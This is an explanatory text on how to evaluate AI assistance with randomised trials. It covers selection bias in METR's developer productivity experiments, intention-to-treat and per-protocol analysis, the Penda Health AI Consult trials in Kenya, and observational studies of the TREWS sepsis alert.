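Random assignment makes the arms comparable only among the people and tasks that enter the trial. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran into this problem with experienced open-source programmers.

METR ran its first experiment from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR started a second experiment that August with newer tools. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer considered this design reliable.

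The second experiment had 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. It estimates a 4% reduction for the 47 new developers, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

Selection happened in two ways before randomization. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to this. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

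METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit of AI for these developers. The worked example shows why. If people kept half of the 150 moved cases out of the trial, the remaining 925 cases would gain 30 correct decisions instead of 60. The measured effect would be 3.2 points instead of 6.0, and no one could detect the missing cases from the trial's own data.

The argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up, but in the first experiment they overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. The blogger TFD (2026) tested the assumption on the public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Before the assignment, developers had predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks where they expected AI to save at least an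 hour, and 5% on the rest. This supports METR's reading only weakly, because TFD reports no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a larger difference. TFD arrives at a speedup of 20% by assuming that half the relevant work is missing and making other assumptions that deliberately favour AI.

Problems after the assignment made the estimates even less reliable. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks where AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Some also did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

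### What METR tried next

METR listed several alternatives, including shorter experiments with higher pay and assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Assigning AI use by developer would stop people from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind, but it would make an effect harder to detect and make developers who dislike working without AI even less willing to join.

METR (2026) also tried to estimate the benefit without a control group. It had a language model use 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same results. Dividing this by the time people actually spent gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13. The method accounts for users rejecting some of the agent's work, because rejected work counts as zero output while the time spent on it still counts. METR regards the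 figures as a soft upper bound, since people use the agent where they expect it to help and sometimes do work they would otherwise have skipped. The person with the largest savings ran more than two agents at once on average, a benefit that an experiment assigning one task at a time could miss.

The choice of tasks affects the estimate even when nobody avoids the control group. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who used to write four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, at an hour each. With AI, a code change takes half an hour, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight code changes a day. AI cuts the time for the old day's work from eight hours to six, a productivity gain of 33%, and for the new day's work from twelve hours to eight, a gain of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the engineer allocates time well, the gain in the value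 of the work lies between the two. An experiment on tasks that people chose because they had AI will therefore tend to overstate that gain.

A survey does not require taking AI away from anyone. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question, and 3 times the speed. METR warns that such answers may be too high, and its own staff, who knew about earlier overestimates, gave the lowest. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, but it suggests why paying people to work without AI is becoming expensive.

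Between August and October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR used internal performance data, staffing records, surveys and about 15 interviews. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Nobody randomised access to AI, so this figure depends on METR's judgement about the other causes. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can only partly check that judgement.

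METR returned to randomisation in a pilot published in November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Participants had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because METR set the task, participants could not hold back tasks where AI helps most, and nobody had to work without AI. But the comparison measures only the advantage of one model over the other on a single task, not the benefit of either over working without AI.

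## Intention-to-treat: the effect of offering the advice

To estimate the effect of offering advice, an evaluator takes the average result of all cases assigned to access and subtracts the average result of all cases assigned to no access:

ITT = (average Y where Z = 1) − (average Y where Z = 0)

An intention-to-treat analysis counts every case in the arm the coin toss assigned it to. A case stays in the advice arm even if the doctor never reads the advice, and in the control arm even if the doctor consults a free chatbot. In the worked example, the estimated effect of offering the advice is 79.5% − 73.5% = 6.0 percentage points. With 1,000 cases per arm, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.3 to 9.7 points.

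Randomisation protects this comparison because it happens before anyone accepts or refuses advice. What people then do with the advice is part of the effect, so it cannot bias the estimate. *Why intention-to-treat matters* (Ferreira and Tanni, 2026) gives the example of a trial of two kinds of breathing support in which 117 of 1,766 patients switched to the other kind, some because they were getting worse. Dropping those patients would leave a healthier group than the one the researchers randomised.

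The ITT estimate also requires no assumption about how the advice works. If reading the advice makes a doctor look more carefully at a patient without changing the diagnosis, the estimate includes any effect of that extra attention. Attributing all 6.0 points to the cases where the advice changed the diagnosis, however, requires assuming that the advice affects outcomes only by changing the diagnosis.

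### Three situations behind a result near zero

Suppose the trial had found 73.5% in both arms. At least three situations would produce this result. The model may make the same decisions as the person, mistakes included, so its advice is useless. The model may be much better than the person, but the person ignores its advice. Or the advice may correct as many errors as it introduces.

| Situation | AI alone correct | Decisions matching the advice, without and with it | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Errors introduced per 1,000 |
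|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless advice | 73.5% | 100% and 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Good advice, ignored | 88.5% | 70% and 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Help and harm cancel out | 74.5% | 60% and 90% | 150 | 150 |

A hospital should respond differently to each situation. It might replace the useless model, work on how doctors receive the good one, and find out which cases the third one gets wrong. The hospital can't determine which situation it is in from the ITT estimate, but it can if it has stored the AI's advice. It can identify the third situation from the match rates and distinguish the first two by the AI's accuracy on its own.

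Offering the advice may also have an effect that the trial was too small to detect. With 1,000 cases per arm and no observed difference, the confidence interval would extend almost 4 points either side of zero.

The benefits and harms of a language model's advice nearly cancelled out in a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked community health workers to write a care plan for each patient, read the model's feedback and revise the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and rated both plans without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the physicians saw little or no improvement. The model's recommendations were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as towards them. The workers followed about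 a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. The study compared plans before and after the advice, and every worker saw the advice, so it gives no ITT estimate. But a trial of access to this tool could easily have found no effect.

### Ignored advice in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can then keep the original decision.

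From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits by whether the clinician had been assigned the tool (intention-to-treat). Physicians who did not know which visits had involved the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%).

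In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%). Because AI Consult ran silently in the control group, Penda could count the visits that ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in each group ended that way, so showing the alerts had changed little. Penda reviewed the alerts, found most of them good, and concluded that clinicians were ignoring useful advice. It made the software faster, coached clinicians, and told them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the control group.

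The promotion probably explains some of the larger effect, but Penda did not randomise it, and the intervals for the two periods overlap. Clinicians also had time to learn. The share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the control group. Such learning counts towards the ITT effect, although it doesn't show up as acceptance of any particular alert.

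The study did not show that patients in the AI group recovered better than those in the control group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda had these answers for only 39% of visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to measure patient outcomes, which began on 22 April 2025, four days after that rollout ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and analysed 9,347 patient visits. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing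 unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which arm the patient was in.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
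| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Comprehensive notes | | | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds with AI Consult. The ratio for treatment failure is below 1, but its interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish an effect.

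The trial didn't rule out a useful effect. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their model estimates 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. A co-author told NPR, in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Many of these patients would have recovered whatever the officer did, so a better decision often doesn't change the outcome.

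The last three rows come from the panel's review of 2,000 visits. They are good evidence that the notes improved but weaker evidence that care did, because the tool reads the notes and points out what is missing. In the Nigerian study, academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the plans written with the model's help, while the physicians who had examined the patients saw little difference. The Kenyan trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or the treatment of high blood pressure.

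The tool may have influenced the control group too. Half of Penda's clinicians had been using AI Consult until the week before the trial. If the trial assigned officers without regard to earlier use, about half of its control group had just spent up to eleven weeks with the tool, and anything they learned from it would shrink the difference between the arms.

### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

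The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, with an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favors the tool. Michigan Public reported the adjusted result, as a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it.

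The likely reason is that the two arms' visits were distributed differently across clinics. The control and AI arms had 585 and 90 visits at the Pipeline clinic, 401 and 1,088 at Zimmerman, and 24 and 329 at Kawangware. If failures are more common at some clinics, the raw difference between the arms partly reflects differences between clinics.

A hypothetical trial with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. The tool cuts the failure rate by a fifth in both, from 1.0% to 0.8% in clinic A and from 4.0% to 3.2% in clinic B.

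| | Patients without AI | Failures | Patients with AI | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 2,500 | 25 | 1,500 | 12 |
| Clinic B | 1,500 | 60 | 2,500 | 80 |
| Both | 4,000 | 85 (2.1%) | 4,000 | 92 (2.3%) |

The overall rate is higher with the tool because more of its patients attended clinic B. Comparing patients within each clinic recovers the reduction of a fifth. Agweyu and colleagues' model adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers. Its estimates favour the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be, because this kind of model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

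In *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of odds ratio. A marginal ratio pools all patients before comparing the arms, while a cluster-specific ratio compares the arms within each group and then averages. The two generally differ even when the arms are perfectly balanced. In one trial that they reanalysed, the odds ratio ranged from 1.38 to 1.83 depending on the estimand. This can't explain the Kenyan reversal, though. If the odds ratio were the same in every group, pooling would move it towards 1 but never past it. The estimated difference of 5 fewer failures per 1,000, which isn't a ratio, also favours the tool.

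Because the arms were so uneven, the adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but it depends more on the model than a simple subtraction does. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* warns that mixed-effects models, like the one used here, can give biased estimates when outcomes depend on the size of the group. That could happen if the busiest officers also had the highest failure rates. Randomising officers separately within each clinic, as Penda had done in the earlier study, would have made the adjustment less important.

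### What the officers did with the alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 alerts and mostly so in 424, for a total of 91.8%. It rated the advice neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 (57.3%) and not at all in 232 (23.2%). The panel considered 716 of these responses (71.6%) unjustified.

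At least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who had followed the AI's advice at least in part, since only 232 responses ignored it completely. Bad advice can explain at most 82 of the 716, because only 82 alerts were rated neutral or worse. Subtracting those 82 and all 195 cases of full adherence leaves 716 − 82 − 195 = 439. So in at least 439 of the 1,000 alerts, an officer departed wholly or partly from safe advice without what the panel considered a good reason.

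These figures count against the first explanation of the null result, that the advice was useless, and give some support to the second, that the advice was good but officers underused it. They don't show that following more of the advice would have reduced treatment failures. Advice to record a missing temperature, for example, can be safe and appropriate without affecting whether a child recovers. The published figures also don't link adherence to patients' outcomes. Even if they did, the comparison would be confounded because officers chose which alerts to follow.

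The figures also don show how many decisions the alerts changed. The tool was switched off for the control arm, and the trial has no count of the flagged problems that officers would have fixed unprompted. In the earlier study's control group, 45% to 50% of visits began with a red alert that nobody saw, but only about 40% ended with one, which suggests that officers would have fixed some problems without seeing the alerts.

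The third explanation, cancellation, is harder to judge from red alerts alone, since they leave out yellow advice and the problems that the tool missed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found some help and some harm from the tool's previous version. The tool gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, a risk in the officer's first notes was gone from the final notes. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. The previous tool probably helped more often than it harmed, but the balance is much closer than one might expect given that its management advice matched local guidelines in 99% of visits.

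### Patients who dropped out of the analysis

An ITT analysis should include every randomised case, but the Kenyan trial's analysis included nearly every case rather than all of them. According to its methods section, the ITT analysis kept visits in which an officer from the other arm saw the patient. But the flow diagram shows that the researchers removed 306 visits that involved officers from both arms. They later removed another 254 in which several officers from the same arm saw the patient, although those patients' assignment was not in doubt.

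Handovers may not be random. An officer might call in a colleague for a difficult case, and an alert might prompt the call. The second group of exclusions was almost the same size in both arms (130 with the tool and 124 without). This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the patients were equally ill.

The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm. These are small fractions of the total, but the arms differ by only eight failures. *Conducting and Emulating Trials to Study Effects of Social Interventions* points out that even an ITT estimate needs strong assumptions about why people went missing when follow-up is incomplete.

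Alongside the ITT result, the trial reports a "per-protocol" result, which is also 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08). This analysis differs only in leaving out 33 control visits, because a software error had briefly given some control officers access to the tool. Officers counted as following the protocol if they worked in their assigned arm, even if they dismissed every alert, so the result does not estimate the effect of following the advice.

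### Whether the estimate applies elsewhere

Penda can decide whether to switch the tool on, but not whether officers follow good alerts and ignore bad ones. The ITT effect is the effect of switching the tool on. For this reason, *Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments*, a European consensus on trials in bowel disease, makes ITT the primary analysis for trials under everyday conditions. The Kenyan trial was run under such conditions. Its researchers added no incentives to follow the advice and describe the result as effectiveness in routine care.

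Critics reply that ITT measures only the effect of offering the treatment. *Intention-to-treat. What is the question?* objects to reports that treat it as conclusive evidence of whether a treatment works, since it can't show how treatments compare among people who adhere to them. A further problem with AI advice is that uptake depends on the setting, so the same model can have different ITT effects in different places. Suppose a second hospital buys the tool from the worked example, but its more sceptical doctors change their minds in only 50 of the 150 moved cases, with the same accuracy in those cases. The effect there is 2.0 points, compared with 6.0 at the first hospital. At a third hospital, managers penalise doctors for overruling the AI, so the doctors follow all of its advice, and the effect is 1.0 point.

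Uptake at Penda's clinics changed quickly. The first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when an officer asked for it. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits between February and October 2024. Trials in the first and last of those months would have tested the same software at very different levels of use. The early-2025 study included coaching and feedback on each clinician's record, which the later trial did not add, so the two studies estimate the effects of different policies in the same clinics.

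The model also changes over time. The trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which is far behind the models available in late 2026, and Agweyu and colleagues present their result as a benchmark for its time. An evaluator can't update the estimate by substituting a newer model's accuracy, because officers may respond differently to the newer model's advice. If they keep refusing the same kinds of advice, much of the improvement will have no effect. If they notice that the alerts are more reliable and follow more of them, the effect could grow by more than the gain in accuracy.

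A clinic network could keep its estimate current by withholding the advice from a small random group of officers after each update. This group would be far too small to detect a change in a 2% failure rate, so the network would have to track a more common outcome, such as treatment errors that independent physicians find in the notes.

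## Per-protocol analysis: what goes wrong when only accepted advice is counted

In the worked example, the AI alone is right in 74.5% of cases and people in the control arm were right in 73.5%, so following every piece of advice would add only 1.0 percentage point. People who saw the advice adopted it in 750 of 1,000 cases, and 645 of those decisions (86.0%) were correct. Comparing only those decisions with the control arm gives a difference of 12.5 points, which overstates the benefit of following the advice.

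Researchers call both figures "per-protocol". The 1.0-point figure is a per-protocol effect, the effect if everyone followed a stated protocol, here adopting all the advice. The 12.5-point figure comes from a naive per-protocol comparison, which keeps only the cases where people followed the protocol and ignores why they did. Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, point out that the naive comparison is valid only if people depart from the protocol more or less at random.

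### When the per-protocol effect is worth knowing

Murray, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials*, recommend reporting a per-protocol effect alongside the intention-to-treat effect. In one of their examples, a trial of hormone therapy after menopause, women assigned to hormones developed breast cancer at 1.25 times the rate of women assigned to a placebo. But after six years only 58% of the hormone group and 62% of the placebo group were still taking their pills. An analysis that adjusted for this estimated a ratio of 1.68 for continuous use. A woman who intends to take the hormones as prescribed needs to know the larger figure.

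A per-protocol effect is also easier to apply to other settings. In the worked example, the tool's intention-to-treat effect was 6.0 points at the first hospital and 2.0 points at a hospital with more sceptical doctors. The effect of adopting all the advice is 1.0 point at both hospitals, provided that their doctors perform equally well without the tool and see similar cases.

The protocol has to be specific, but it can allow exceptions. In a trial of the heart drug candesartan, the protocol allowed patients to stop taking it if they developed low blood pressure or abnormal kidney function. Murray and colleagues count patients who stopped for either reason as still following the protocol. A protocol for AI advice could tell doctors to adopt each recommendation unless the patient has an allergy missing from the model's input. The Kenyan trial's per-protocol analysis did not use a protocol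 of this kind.

### What the naive comparisons measure

The data from the worked example allow several naive comparisons, and they disagree widely.

| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted cases against the whole control arm | 86.0% − 73.5% | +12.5 points |
| Accepted against refused cases in the advice arm | 86.0% − 60.0% | +26.0 points |
| Accepted cases against all other cases in both arms | 86.0% − 70.8% | +15.2 points |
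| Decisions that match the advice, in each arm | 86.0% − 90.0% | −4.0 points |
| Actual effect of adopting all the advice | 74.5% − 73.5% | +1.0 point |

People mostly accept advice when the case is easy or they already agree with it. In the worked example, people already agreed with the advice in 600 of the 750 accepted cases, and they decided 540 of those 600 correctly. The naive comparison counts all 540 correct decisions as the AI's contribution, although people would have made the same decisions without it.

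This selection accounts for 4.5 of the 12.5 points. Without the advice, people would have been right in 585 of the 750 accepted cases, or 78.0%, compared with 73.5% of all cases. The other 8.0 points are a real effect of the advice, but only in the accepted cases. In the refused cases, adopting the advice would have lowered accuracy from 60% to 40%. A gain of 8.0 points in three quarters of cases and a loss of 20 points in the remaining quarter average out to the 1.0 point.

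The cases where people refused the AI's advice were hard, so they were right in only 60% of them, but refusing was still the better choice. The 26-point comparison is the most misleading because it seems to show that refusing the advice made people less accurate.

The 15.2 points come from an "as-treated" analysis, which groups cases by the treatment they actually received. Dodd, White and Williamson (2017) consider this unlikely ever to be valid because it ignores the random assignment (*A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*).

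An evaluator might try to make the comparison fairer by also limiting the control arm to decisions that match the stored advice. The AI then appears to do harm, because the 600 matching decisions in the control arm are all agreeing cases, while the 750 in the advice arm include the 150 moved cases, in which the AI is right only 70% of the time.

A naive comparison can even show a large benefit from advice that has no influence. Suppose people had ignored the AI in the 150 moved cases as well. The advice would then have changed no decisions, and both arms would have scored 73.5%. But 90% of the 600 decisions that still matched the advice would have been correct, for an apparent gain of 16.5 points.

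### Patients who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of drugs for men who had survived a heart attack, produced a real example of this. One of the drugs, clofibrate, did not measurably reduce deaths. Within five years, 20.0% of the men assigned to it had died, compared with 20.9% of those assigned to a placebo. Yet men who took at least 80% of their clofibrate died much less often than men who took less, as if the drug worked for those who actually used it. In 1980 the investigators published the same comparison for the placebo. Murray and Hernán reprint the figures:

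| Five-year mortality | Took at least 80% | Took less | Difference | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 9.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 13.1 points | 9.4 points |

A placebo shouldn't prevent 13 deaths per 100 men, so the men who took it reliably must have been healthier or lived differently, either from the start or as the trial went on. The investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, such as age, smoking and earlier heart attacks, but most of the difference remained.

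The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* (2009) describes the same pattern in a trial of aspirin after heart attacks. Among people who took their pills reliably, 6.1% of the aspirin group and 5.1% of the placebo group died. Among those who did not, 21.9% and 22.0% died. People who take pills reliably may look after themselves in other ways, and a serious illness can both stop someone taking pills and kill them. The commentary concludes that intention-to-treat remains the safest analysis and that "per-protocol" is the wrong name for this kind of comparison.

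The placebo also gave the investigators a check: they could compare reliable clofibrate takers with reliable placebo takers. The rates were 15.0% and 15.1%, which agrees with the intention-to-treat result because similar men took their capsules reliably in both arms. A trial of AI advice lacks this check because people in the control arm have no advice to accept or refuse. The closest substitute is to select control decisions that match the stored advice, which gave the misleading −4.0 points above.

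### The TREWS sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and delays in treating it can be fatal. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, uses machine learning to monitor hospital records and alert staff to patients who may have sepsis. A clinician then records whether they agree with the alert.

In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS in five hospitals, where it had monitored 590,736 patients. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics, they compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for how patients presented and how ill they were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1). This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies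 mortality of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it. Patients with prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

This comparison has the same structure as the one between accepted and refused cases that gave 26 points in the worked example, except that Adams and colleagues adjusted theirs. Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so even perfect adjustment would give the effect of confirming alerts promptly, not the effect of installing TREWS.

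Leaving out patients who were already on antibiotics removes only some of the cases in which the doctor already agreed with the alert. A doctor who already suspects sepsis and is waiting for a blood test may confirm the alert within minutes, but that patient would have received prompt treatment even without it.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) rated the study at serious risk of bias from confounding. They argue that prompt confirmation plausibly depends on how the illness progresses, how clear the diagnosis is and how many staff are on duty. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* also notes that a patient whose alert waits for hours may have an overwhelmed care team. Adjusting for how ill the patient is doesn't remove that difference. Roy Adams, a co-author of the study who specialises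 in causal inference, told Freethink that the researchers had tried to control for as many factors as possible.

The bias could also make prompt confirmation look less useful than it is, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. Nobody can tell the direction of the bias from the published comparison, partly because the patients without prompt confirmation are a mixed group. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), clinicians evaluated 73% of TREWS alerts within three hours and 89% eventually, and they confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Some of the unconfirmed patients with sepsis therefore had an alert that nobody opened, which suggests a busy ward, and others had one that a clinician read and wrongly dismissed, which suggests a confusing case.

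The researchers described their result as an association, but some later articles describe it less carefully. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that mortality "was reduced" when clinicians acted on alerts within three hours, and treats this as evidence that the alert can improve outcomes. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) does mention that residual confounding is possible because the clinicians' response was not randomised.

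### Later evidence on sepsis alerts

Taj and colleagues searched for studies up to the end of May 2026 and included randomised trials of other sepsis alerts, but none of TREWS. In a Thai emergency department, Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) found that 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% with a conventional one. In an American trial of 598 patients, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. So alerts can speed up treatment, which makes a benefit from TREWS plausible, but we can't estimate from these trials how many deaths it prevents.

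Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared sepsis mortality before and after two emergency departments introduced another alert, COMPOSER. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than their model predicted without the alert (interval 0.3 to 3.5). They included patients whether or not staff acted on the alert, so selective uptake could not bias the result, although other changes in the departments could have. Taj and colleagues did not pool this result with the TREWS figure because the two studies estimate different effects.

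The same caution applies to *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), which pooled 18 studies and found mortality 19% lower with an alert system (interval 9% to 29%). This is close to the 18.7% for TREWS, but the pooled figure compares patients treated with and without an alert system, so the similarity doesn't confirm the TREWS result.

A hospital group that introduces an alert in stages can avoid selecting on uptake. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied an alert for general deterioration in 19 American hospitals. In 15,487 hospital stays, the patient's risk score reached the alert threshold after the system went live. In another 28,462, it reached the threshold at hospitals still waiting for the system. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower in relative terms in the first group (interval 10% to 22%). Hospitals that went first may have been better organised,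 but the staff's choice of which alerts to act on can't explain the result.

### Weighting and standardisation

An evaluator who still wants a per-protocol effect can try to correct for the reasons people accept advice. Hernán and Robins (2017) argued for this approach in medicine in *Per-Protocol Analyses of Pragmatic Trials*. The correction treats the accepted cases as an unrepresentative sample of all cases and uses recorded information to make them representative. Random assignment no longer protects the result, because a per-protocol analysis is an observational study that uses data from a trial, as *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects* explains.

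Suppose the evaluator in the worked example recorded the difficulty of each case before anyone saw the advice, and half the cases were easy:

| | 500 easy cases | 500 hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing cases (AI right) | 400 (380) | 200 (160) |
| Moved cases (AI right) | 50 (45) | 100 (60) |
| Refused cases (AI right) | 50 (10) | 200 (90) |
| Person alone correct | 425 (85.0%) | 310 (62.0%) |
| AI alone correct | 435 (87.0%) | 310 (62.0%) |
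| Accepted advice correct | 425 of 450 (94.4%) | 220 of 300 (73.3%) |

People accepted the advice in 90% of the easy cases but only 60% of the hard ones, so easy cases are over-represented among the accepted ones. Standardisation calculates the accuracy of accepted advice separately for easy and hard cases, then averages the two in the proportions found among all cases:

0.5 × 94.4% + 0.5 × 73.3% = 83.9%

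Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer by counting each accepted case 1/p times, where p is the probability of acceptance in a case of that difficulty. An accepted easy case counts 1/0.9 = 1.11 times and an accepted hard case 1/0.6 = 1.67 times. The 450 accepted easy cases therefore count as 500, and so do the 300 accepted hard cases. When there are many recorded factors instead of one, the evaluator estimates p with a statistical model.

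The adjusted effect is 83.9% − 73.5% = 10.4 points. The adjustment removed 2.1 of the 11.5 points of error. It would have removed all 11.5 if, among cases of the same difficulty, acceptance were unrelated to whether the advice was right. But people can recognise bad advice in ways that the labels "easy" and "hard" don't capture. In the easy cases, 94.4% of the advice people accepted was right, compared with 20% of the advice they refused. In the hard cases, the figures were 73.3% and 45%.

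In this example, scoring the stored advice directly would be simpler than weighting. Weighting is for outcomes, such as a patient's recovery, that an evaluator observes only under the decision the person made.

Weighting can work well when the evaluator has recorded the right factor. In *Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects*, Cole, Edwards and colleagues (2023) took a trial in which a drug had no apparent effect on preterm birth, with a risk ratio of 1.00. They supposed that most women in the drug group with a short cervix, who have twice the risk, had departed from the protocol. Dropping everyone who departed gave a ratio of 0.74, which falsely suggested a benefit. Weighting by cervical length brought it back to 1.02. They invented the departures, so they knew what to adjust for. They also list seven trials published in 2022 and 2023 that reported per-protocol results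 without this kind of adjustment.

### A test on the placebo data

The Coronary Drug Project is a harder test because nobody knows all the reasons why men took their capsules, although the true effect of taking a placebo on mortality is presumably zero. In 2016, Murray and Hernán reanalysed the placebo arm using information from follow-up visits, such as new chest pain or heart failure, which the 1980 analysis had no method of including. The mortality difference was 11.0 percentage points before adjustment, 7.0 after adjustment for characteristics at the start, and 2.5 (interval −2.1 to 7.0) after weighting for what happened later.

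Much of the improvement came from redefining adherence. The 1980 analysis assumed that a man who missed a visit had taken none of his capsules. Men close to death missed more visits, so this rule made them look less adherent. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward a man's last recorded adherence level for up to two missed visits, then dropped him from the analysis. When they applied the 1980 rule with the new weighting, the difference was still 7.6 points (2.0 to 13.1).

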